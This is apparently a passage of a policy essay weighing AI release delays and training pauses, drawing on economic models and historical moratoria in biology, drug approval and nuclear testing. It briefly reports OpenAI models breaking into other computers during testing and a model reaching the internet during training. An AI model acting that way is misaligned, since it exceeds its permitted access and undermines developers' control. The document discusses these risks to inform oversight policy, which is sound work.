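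The paper favours slow adoption but provides little support for short release delays, because society would learn almost nothing about the risk in 30 days. Under the paper's rule for updating beliefs, the 20% chance of disaster would fall to 19.9% after a month without a disaster, 19.6% after six months and 8.4% after 20 years.

Acemoglu and Lensman's more useful finding is that a government can improve on an unregulated market by temporarily keeping a technology out of the most dangerous sectors and letting the others choose whether to use it. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 were a little like this, since they held back help with hacking and biology but left everything else available to customers. The paper also explains that companies left to themselves go too fast because they count the profit from a new technology but only part of the harm it does to others.

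In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) disputes the assumption that society can learn about a technology's harms just by waiting, which he calls "lab learning". In his model, society discovers harm only when people use the technology. The model has two periods, and each unit of use brings a benefit b, plus a larger damage d if the technology is harmful. If a share x of the economy adopts a harmful technology in the first period, society discovers the harm with probability x.

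Suppose a technology brings a benefit b in each period it is used, but has a probability μ of being harmful, in which case it does damage d. Suppose also that use can stop completely once the harm is known, and let δ be the weight given to the second period. Adopting the technology everywhere at once is then worth b − μd in the first period and δ(1 − μ)b in the second, because people keep using it only if it proved harmless. The total can be positive even when b − μd is negative, and then it makes sense to accept an expected loss now to learn whether the technology is harmful.

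The next table shows how much of the economy should adopt the technology at first, calculated from Gans's assumptions with a benefit of 1, a damage of 4 and a weight of 0.9 on the second period.

| Chance that it is harmful | No way to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | All | 69% |
| 28% | None | All | 42% |
| 35% | None | All | None |
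| 45% | None | None | None |

If people can reverse the adoption of a technology, the chance to learn from using it favours adopting it faster, even for someone fairly pessimistic. If they can't, the chance to learn makes an optimist more cautious and a moderate pessimist a little more willing to adopt, so both choose a partial rollout. This is a better argument for staged release than either paper makes explicitly.

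Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about whether people can learn AI's dangers before it is widely used, and the answer depends on the danger. Testers can find hacking ability in a laboratory, but not the effects of mass use. Early results may also mislead. Gans gives the example of education, where AI may first make assessment harder and discourage students, and only later prove valuable as a personal tutor. A long delay makes most sense for dangers that testers can find in a laboratory and nobody can reverse, such as help with making a pathogen. It makes least sense for the gradual social effects of a hosted product.

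The model also assumes that a trial with 5% of users discovers the harm only 5% of the time. Real trials can discover it far more often. A few hundred testers on systems that the developer monitors may find more faults than a million customers who aren't looking for them. In that case society can learn much of what it needs from a small release, and has less reason to wait or to rush.

### Bostrom's case for a short pause at the end

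Bostrom asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never, and a launch kills everyone with probability x, launching lengthens the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

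A third option is to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let p₀ be the risk of extinction today, and let it decline at a continuous rate r. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. Life expectancy is highest after a wait of

(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)] years,

or with no wait if this is negative. The table applies the formula to several cases.

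| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes the most sense when the risk is high and safety work lowers it slowly but steadily. If safety work lowers the risk very quickly, a short wait is enough. If it achieves very little, waiting isn't worth the deaths from ordinary causes in the meantime.

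Bostrom then allows safety work to speed up once a system capable of AGI exists, since researchers can study the system itself. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress and perhaps another year of fast progress. In many versions of his model, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He favours having a leading developer use up its lead on such a pause, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

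This is an argument for delaying release rather than pausing training early. Amodei gives a similar reason for slowing down now rather than in 2023, which is that capable models are more useful to study. But the argument assumes that developers can study a dangerous system without losing control of it. OpenAI's models broke into other computers during testing, so a model may be dangerous even before release. Bostrom could respond that developers should use the pause to make testing secure, though they would have to do some of that work before the pause began.

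The numbers also have little bearing on ordinary releases. About 170,000 people die each day, or about five million a month. A month's delay to a new model would lose that many lives only if the model could end nearly all death at once. Delaying a somewhat better chatbot would lose a tiny fraction of that number.

Bostrom's strongest assumption is that only people alive today count. He leaves future generations for later work, but mentions his 2003 finding that very long delays can be best if future people count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction. In a note posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless calls the paper a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*,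 a reader objected that people want more than years of life, including happy children and a world that does not end. The reply was that people also want their parents to live, which is a reason to hurry.

Häggström's objection is fair about the politics, since companies can quote a 97% threshold without the caveats. But readers can reject the threshold and still accept that a pause is most useful when there is something worth studying.

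### A rule for a single delay

The decision to hold back one model is much smaller, and a simple inequality captures most of it. A delay pays if

p × d × (1 − q) × L > B × t.

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, d is the chance that the delay lets someone catch and fix it, and q is the chance that a rival's model causes the same harm anyway. L is the loss if the harm occurs (not the follower lag), B is the benefit the model would bring each month, and t is the delay in months.

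Suppose there is a 2% chance of a serious flaw, testers would catch and fix it half the time, and no rival would cause the same harm. If L is the loss the flaw would cause, a one-month delay prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 × L, or 1% of L. The delay is worthwhile if L is greater than 100 months of benefit. If there is a 60% chance that a rival causes the harm anyway, the expected loss prevented falls to 0.4% of L, and L has to exceed 250 months of benefit.

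| p | d | q | A one-month delay pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 0% | 100 months of benefit |
| 2% | 50% | 60% | 250 months |
| 2% | 10% | 60% | 1,250 months |
| 0.2% | 50% | 60% | 2,500 months |

If the model would bring $100 million of benefit a month, the loss would have to exceed $10 billion in the first case and $25 billion in the second. A disaster costing $1 billion, the threshold for catastrophic damage in the three state laws, would not justify the delay by itself, but an epidemic that killed many thousands of people easily could. The inequality therefore supports delaying models that might cause very large harm and releasing most others with little delay.

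A delay is harder to justify if nobody uses it well. Cutting d from 50% to 10% raises the threshold fivefold, so a company or government that asks for a month should say what it will test and how it could fix what it finds. The same applies to an extension. If a second month would raise d only from 50% to 60%, it would prevent a fifth as much expected loss as the first month did. With no rival, the loss would have to exceed 500 months of benefit to justify the second month.

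Competition can reduce both the harm that waiting prevents and the benefit that customers lose by waiting. If a rival is likely to cause the same harm, it probably also sells a similar model. Suppose that model provides 60% of the benefit in the meantime. Only 40% of B is then at stake, and for waiting to be worthwhile, the loss still has to exceed 100 months of the full benefit, the same as with no rival. The objection that someone else will release the model anyway is therefore a weaker reason not to wait than it first appears, at least for customers, though the company still loses its sales.

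The formula leaves out a good deal:

- It treats each month's benefit as lost, although some of it only arrives later. A shop that starts using a model in July instead of June loses a month of savings, but a mathematician may get the same proof a month late.
- It counts only flaws that testers can find during the wait. A delay also postpones the discovery of flaws that only wide use reveals.
- It ignores repairs outside the model. Project Glasswing did much of its good by fixing other people's software, which reduces L.
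- It ignores what the model might do inside the company during the delay, and whether the delay encourages rivals to wait or to race.
- It adds up gains and losses without asking who gets them. The people who would benefit from an early release are often not the ones an attack would hurt.
- It uses averages. Many people would pay extra to avoid a small chance of a disaster that nobody could reverse.

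The largest practical problem is that nobody knows p, and two competent testers' estimates of it could easily differ by a factor of ten. The second and fourth rows of the table differ only in p. That tenfold difference raises the loss needed to justify the delay from 250 months of benefit to 2,500. A calculation like this is most useful for finding out which number people disagree about.

### What drug approval shows

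Drug approval is the best-measured example of a long wait before release. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors in many countries prescribed thalidomide, a sedative, to pregnant women, and thousands of their babies were born with severe deformities. Relatively few American women took it, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it without better evidence that it was safe.

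Congress responded in 1962 with a law that, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked before it could be approved. The FDA had already been reviewing drugs for safety since 1938, and that review had kept thalidomide off the American market. Studies of the 1962 law therefore measure the losses caused by the added requirements and don't show that the earlier safety review was a mistake.

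Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist, published the best-known estimate in 1973. He calculated that the law had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, he also found that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the proportion of ineffective ones. He estimated its net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

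According to Reason (1973), Peltzman also estimated the benefit of preventing a "typical" drug disaster, such as thalidomide, through two more years of tests. Reason also predicted that the FDA's defenders would reject his premise that consumers can judge for themselves whether a drug works. That objection has some force, since a patient who recovers can't tell whether the drug was responsible. It is also unclear how much of the decline in new drugs the law caused, because the number had begun to fall before 1962. An estimate based on a typical disaster is little help in deciding how much to spend on avoiding one much worse than any so far.

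A later reform provides better evidence about speed. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, in return for faster decisions. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that the earlier access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs submitted under the first two versions of the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused, by its estimate, a loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, which the paper calls an extreme upper bound.

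On these figures, the benefits were at least three times the harm. The years gained were converted from economic value, not counted from patients who lived longer, and the harm excludes side effects of drugs that stayed on sale. The result is still encouraging, because the FDA made decisions faster with the help of more money for reviewers, and manufacturers still had to run trials. The equivalent for AI would be to pay for more testers and better tests before debating whether a review should last 14 days or 90.

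Speed matters most in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerating the approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Delaying a model that could help in an epidemic would similarly forgo very large benefits. A government that can delay releases should therefore also have a way to speed one up, perhaps for a limited group of users.

The comparison between drugs and AI is weakest on who gets hurt. A bad drug mainly harms the patients who take it, but a model can help a criminal harm people who have never used it. Peltzman's appeal to consumer choice is therefore much weaker for hacking or biological weapons. Models are also harder to test than drugs. A manufacturer tests a drug for a particular illness at a particular dose, while customers use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, many of which nobody has thought of yet.

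Drug regulators and AI companies also face different pressures. An FDA official who approves a dangerous drug may have to explain the decision to Congress, while the patients who die waiting for a good drug are hard to identify, so regulators have a reason to be too slow. AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to release a model. They start earning money from a model once it is released and pay for only part of any damage it causes, so they have a reason to be too fast. Peltzman's findings are a useful warning to anyone designing an AI regulator, but weak evidence that AI companies now wait too long.

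Drug delays also last, because competitors can't legally sell an unapproved drug in the United States and patents keep them from copying an approved one for years, so q is close to zero. A pharmaceutical company also doesn't use an unapproved drug to invent the next one, whereas an AI company can use an unreleased model to develop its successor. And a good drug may remain useful for decades, so a year's review takes up little of its useful life. At OpenAI's 2026 pace, by contrast, about six newer main models would be ready before a year-long review of one model ended.

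## Earlier moratoria in biology and nuclear testing

A moratorium halts a whole line of work, for everyone who agrees or is required to comply, until a question about it is settled, whereas drug approval keeps a single product off the market until it has been tested. Moratoria are rare. When flu researchers stopped some of their experiments in January 2012, Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, found only one earlier case in American biomedical research. The six pauses below mostly stopped experiments, not the publication or sale of results, so they resemble a training pause more than a release delay.

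### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals. Robert Pollack, a colleague at another laboratory, worried that such DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in bulk and that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe. By the summer of 1973, another group had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and worried scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to act.

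The Academy asked Berg for help. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on July 26, 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. They asked only for careful thought about a third type, which used ordinary animal DNA. The 11 signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their colleagues would have to postpone or abandon worthwhile work.

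They also said that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, should set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. They called for an international meeting early in 1975 to review the evidence.

The meeting took place on schedule in February 1975, when about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists gathered at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Most of the scientists agreed that the work should resume under strict rules, so the pause ended after seven months. The National Library of Medicine describes the pause as "universally observed".

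The most useful result of the pause was biological containment, which means using bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. At Asilomar, biologists added it to the physical methods they already used to contain dangerous microbes, such as airlocks and protective clothing. NIH's 1976 guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 (standard good practice) to P4 (precautions for the most dangerous known microbes), and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed higher levels of both. Breeding the weakened bacteria took longer than the pause, so researchers had a plan when it ended but still had to develop the bacteria.

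NIH issued the guidelines more than a year after Asilomar, and scientists followed the conference's recommendations in the meantime. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject over a few years, but none became law. The guidelines let NIH loosen the rules as researchers gained experience, and NIH did so when the dangers turned out to be minimal. It did not propose replacing the guidelines altogether until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

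The moratorium probably prevented no disaster, since the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared. It delayed a limited set of experiments by seven months, a small sacrifice when nobody yet knew the fears were exaggerated. The National Library of Medicine, which is part of NIH, credits the scientists' caution with calming the public. This is plausible, but the public was far from calm in 1976, as the events in Cambridge show.

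### The case against Asilomar

Historians have been much less admiring of Asilomar than the scientists who took part. Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright, who both wrote books on the controversy, objected that too few people had defined the problem. The organisers left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. That left the risk of a laboratory accident, which molecular biologists could discuss as experts and reduce with equipment. Most of the people voting wanted to do the experiments. More recently, J. Benjamin Hurlbut has objected that admirers of Asilomar treat it as natural for scientists to decide which risks deserve public attention and for legislators to react.

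The narrow agenda also explains why the conference achieved what it set out to do. Participants could match experiments with containment levels in four days, but they could not have agreed on the ethics of genetic engineering in that time. However, the agenda left out important subjects. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to use the new methods in biological weapons, and no laboratory safety rule could have prevented that.

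A pause that AI developers run themselves could go wrong in the same way. They are likely to choose problems that engineers can solve, such as a model reaching the internet during training. OpenAI did useful work on that problem in September 2026. But the company's engineers don't have the authority, or much incentive, to address whether anyone should build a much stronger model at all.

### The citizens of Cambridge, 1976 to 1977

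In 1976 Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci opposed it, and the city council held two crowded hearings. On July 7 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Less risky experiments could continue. The council also asked for a citizens' board to study the question.

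The city manager chose its members. Some people wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he wrote in a memo that he rejected the idea because he expected it to create antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). He appointed residents with no experience of biological research. According to Cambridge Day, they included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides.

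The board agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under the federal guidelines, with some additions. When it reported in January 1977, Vellucci proposed extending the pause by 90 days and got 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. The council adopted the board's recommendations on February 7. The local pause had also lasted seven months, more than twice as long as planned. Nobody is known to have broken it, but the university's scientists had little choice, because breaking it would have meant publicly defying their own city.

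This is the best evidence from any of these cases that ordinary people can use a pause. The board needed about four months to learn the subject and reach a decision that both sides could accept. The longest release delay in 2026, between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, was only 63 days. But by most estimates, open-weight developers need at least four months to match a leading model, so a citizens' board could conceivably review one frontier model in that time.

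The Cambridge board had some advantages that an AI board would lack. It had to decide only whether one kind of laboratory could operate in one city, and NIH had just written the technical rules. Other cities could decide differently, so if the board made a mistake, only Cambridge would have lost some research or faced some risk. However, the board depended on what experts told it, and according to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished case. AI companies could afford to spend much more on presenting theirs.

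### Bird flu, 2012 to 2013

In late 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, revealed that they had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

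On January 20, 2012, the two team leaders and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to any research that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. Their letter, quoted at length in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, proposed an international forum and recognised a need to "clearly explain the benefits of this important research". Berg's group had asked whether their experiments were safe, whereas the flu researchers had mostly made up their minds and wanted to give governments and the public time to reach the same view.

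The United States used the pause to adopt a policy on research that others could misuse, and several countries used it to review their laboratory rules, but the reviewers disagreed. *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) reports that Canada's public health agency concluded that such viruses belonged in laboratories with the highest level of containment, while a Dutch commission found that Fouchier's enhanced version of the second-highest level was still good enough.

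In January 2013 the signers ended the pause, which was planned for 60 days but had lasted a year. They did so in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, by Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, although the aims had been met only "in some countries". They argued that the necessary conditions existed in those countries after almost eight months, and that researchers there should go back to work. American laboratories, and foreign ones with American funding, still had to wait for new rules from the US government.

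There is no sign that anyone broke the pause. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of the leading ones had signed. But both papers appeared in full in mid-2012, while the experiments were still on hold. After that, anyone with the skill and equipment could follow the published methods, even if the signers kept to the pause. Similarly, if an AI company paused training after publishing a model's weights, others could still use them.

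### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research, such as Fouchier's, makes a microbe better at causing disease or spreading. In 2014, several accidents with dangerous microbes at American government laboratories came to light. On October 17, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. SARS and MERS are serious respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.

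Officials stopped experiments already under way if they funded them through contracts, and asked scientists with grants to pause voluntarily. NIH first identified 18 projects. Its director later counted 21 and said that 10 had received exemptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* (2017). The National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) explains that several of the exempted projects were trying to develop an animal model for studying MERS.

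The first orders were too broad. KBIA (2014) reported that Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher who had signed the 2012 letter, told the government's advisers that her order also covered the monitoring of flu viruses already in circulation. That November, the U.S. Government (2014) said that flu surveillance should generally continue. A regulator halting AI training could easily make the same mistake, because a single training run may make a model both more capable and better behaved.

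Officials planned to end the pause on funding gain-of-function research within a year. An advisory board would spend six months on recommendations, and the government would take three more to write a policy, ending the pause when it adopted one. Contractors wrote a long assessment of risks and benefits, the National Academies held two public conferences, and the advisory board reported in May 2016, 19 months after the pause began. The policy took another 19 months. NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

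Under the new rules, a panel at the health department had to review the most dangerous proposals before NIH funded them. It reviewed four projects in all, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the department's preparedness office. The panel approved two with changes and rejected the dangerous parts of the other two. Both approved projects had passed scientific review in 2013, before the pause, but did not get funding for this work until 2019.

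Three years of deliberation produced a procedure that officials used four times before the government replaced it. Perhaps very little research was dangerous enough to qualify, but critics think officials sent too few projects to the panel. The government did publish the number of reviews, their outcomes and the names of the reviewed projects it funded, which is more than it has done for frontier AI.

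Whether anyone broke the pause is still in dispute. Reason (2025) states that NIH kept funding gain-of-function research on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH had decided that the experiments didn't meet the definition of such research. U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns against gain-of-function research, reports in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that an informal committee of NIH scientists advised on which proposals the pause covered. Some of the hybrid viruses made in Wuhan later proved more harmful in mice with human genes.

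Officially, whether research violated the pause depended on what scientists could reasonably have anticipated, so a bad result doesn't prove a violation. But the agency that wanted to fund the research also decided whether the pause applied to it. Anthropic's 14-day wait has the same weakness, since Anthropic decides which models must wait.

### The dispute returns in 2025

The COVID-19 pandemic made the debate over gain-of-function research far more bitter, because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory. In *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, issued on May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. NIH stopped taking applications for such work two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive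 Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The policy arrived in July 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that produces any of seven results, such as making a microbe spread more easily, if it could do serious harm to society. An independent body will review borderline projects, within 90 days if practicable. The policy doesn't yet cover privately funded research, and it places few restrictions on purely computational work.

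The suspension was still in place when the policy came out. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH said that flagged projects would stay paused until agencies had issued detailed guidance and the review body existed. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the target, which would make the suspension at least 18 months long.

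Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that forty projects were on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of dangerous research, said the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to frighten people away from infectious disease research in general. Twelve years after the first funding pause, American officials and scientists still don't agree on which experiments are too dangerous.

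### Nuclear testing, 1958 to 1961

By the late 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests was turning up in milk and in children's teeth, and many people wanted the tests to stop. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and agreed that a network of roughly 170 monitoring posts could detect most explosions above five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a treaty would begin.

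The offer prompted a rush of testing, and the United States carried out 37 tests in the last seven weeks before the deadline. The Soviet Union, which had resumed its own tests a month earlier, set off two more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its promise, but he kept to it anyway. From November 3, 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested no nuclear weapons for nearly three years. American scientists did run some experiments that released less energy than a pound of TNT, but the government didn't count these as tests.

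Diplomats used the pause to negotiate, and scientists used it to study how to detect secret tests. The research was good, but it made the negotiations harder by giving the two sides more to disagree about. The Geneva experts had based their estimate for underground tests largely on a single American explosion. Newer data suggested that small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and a physicist calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. American officials therefore wanted more inspections on Soviet soil, which Soviet officials regarded as spying.

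In early 1960 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union came close to a treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests, with a temporary halt to the small ones. But in May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. France, which had never joined the moratorium, had begun testing in February. By then the pause had no formal basis, since President Eisenhower had let his commitment expire at the end of 1959. He promised only to give notice before resuming, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, promised not to test unless the West did.

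The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. It had prepared in secret and announced its decision two days before. By the end of the year it had carried out dozens of tests, including the largest ever, of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but took almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests, partly because its laboratories weren't ready and partly because President Kennedy was reluctant.

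The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is the best historical support for the objection that a competitor can use a pause to get ahead. One side used the joint pause to prepare and gained a head start. Testing also surged afterwards, much as AI capabilities could jump after a pause in training. The nuclear powers carried out about 116 tests in 1958 and about 178 in 1962. The moratorium may have moved many tests to other years without preventing them.

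But negotiators had already worked out much of a treaty during the talks. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, and they resumed negotiations. They still couldn't agree on inspections, because the Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. So they left out underground tests and banned those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. They settled the text in ten days and signed it with Britain on August 5, 1963, though France and China never signed. Fallout declined sharply, but the arms race continued with underground tests.

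### How long the pauses lasted

| Pause | Planned length | Actual length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until a conference early in 1975 | 7 months | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
| Cambridge, 1976 | 3 months | 7 months | The council made the rules law |
| H5N1, 2012 | 60 days | 12 months | The researchers declared it over |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Under a year | 3 years 2 months | The government adopted review rules |
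| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | At least 120 days | At least 14 months | Still in force in late July 2026 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | 1 year | 2 years 10 months | The Soviet Union resumed |

Only the first pause kept to its schedule. The others overran, usually because decision-makers needed longer than they had said. An AI pause could also overrun, or competition could end it too soon, which is the usual worry. NIH had no competitors who could take its customers while it deliberated, so a three-year delay did not force it to decide. An AI company that paused alone would face competitive pressure within weeks. A government that halted training at every American company might not, and those companies could then wait years for a policy.

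### What made the difference

The next table compares the pauses on five features that might explain how they turned out. The two funding pauses share a row because they were alike in most respects.

| | Who had to stop | Could others see a violation? | Money or power at stake | Question to answer | Rule for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists worldwide | Once someone published | Little at first | How to contain the experiments | An international conference |
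| Cambridge | Two universities | Fairly easily | Research grants | Whether to allow one kind of laboratory | A report and a vote |
| H5N1 | A few dozen researchers | Once someone published | Little | Which precautions were enough | 60 days, then the signers' judgement |
| Gain-of-function | Laboratories with federal money | By the funder, if it looked | Research grants | Which research is worth its risks | Adoption of a policy |
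| Nuclear tests | Three governments | Large tests, yes; small underground ones, no | Military advantage | How to verify a ban | None after 1959 |
| Frontier AI | A handful of companies in rival countries | Releases, yes; training, hardly | Huge revenue and national power | Varies | Varies, often the company's own judgement |

The number of participants does little to explain whether a moratorium holds. Three governments could not keep the nuclear moratorium going, while biologists all over the world kept theirs. A small group can also fail because of one member. Time's *Doomsday* compares the Berg letter with an attempt by physicists in 1939 to keep atomic research out of German hands by not publishing it. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie published anyway, and the effort collapsed and did not resume until the following year.

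The potential gain from cheating mattered more. University biologists build their careers by publishing, so a secret experiment during the 1974 moratorium would have been nearly worthless to them, and publishing it would have exposed the violation. NIH also funded most of the work and could withdraw its money. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a better model without revealing when or how it trained the model. No single funder can cut it off, although a government that controls the supply of advanced chips has nearly that much power.

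Recombinant DNA had already attracted some commercial interest. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause, and Herbert Boyer, one of the letter's signers, helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 1977, San Francisco researchers racing to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet approved. The moratorium came just before commercial competition and might not have held two years later. The timing was similarly favorable when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, because language models then earned almost nothing, far less than frontier models earn now.

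Pauses were shorter when they had a clear question to answer. Specialists can write down how to contain particular experiments in four days, and a vote can settle whether a laboratory should open in Cambridge. Advisers spent years on the broader question of which research is worth its risks, and their answer did not last. By this standard, the 2023 pause letter listed far too many tasks for six months. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was much closer to the Berg model, because staff had a specific gap to fix.

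A rule for ending a pause is useful only if it sets a date or a result that someone can check. The 2014 pause was to end when the government completed a policy, but officials lost nothing by being late. A fixed end date would have put pressure on them, but it would also have given scientists a reason to prolong the discussion until their funding returned. Berg's group found a good compromise by setting a date for a decision and leaving the decision open. Anthropic's training delay also has a date for a decision, but its condition for ending is as vague as the one the flu researchers used to end their pause.

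Frontier AI resembles nuclear testing most in that states are rivals and the first to restart gains an advantage. Encouragingly, it also resembles recombinant DNA research in that many of the people asking for restraint do the work themselves. Companies and governments can't do much about the money at stake, but before a pause begins they can choose what question to investigate and the rule for ending the pause.

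The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty worked because it banned only tests that each side could detect from a distance. The equivalent for AI would be a joint delay of releases, which anyone could check by trying to buy access to the model. Companies could still train new models and use them internally, just as the nuclear powers kept testing underground.
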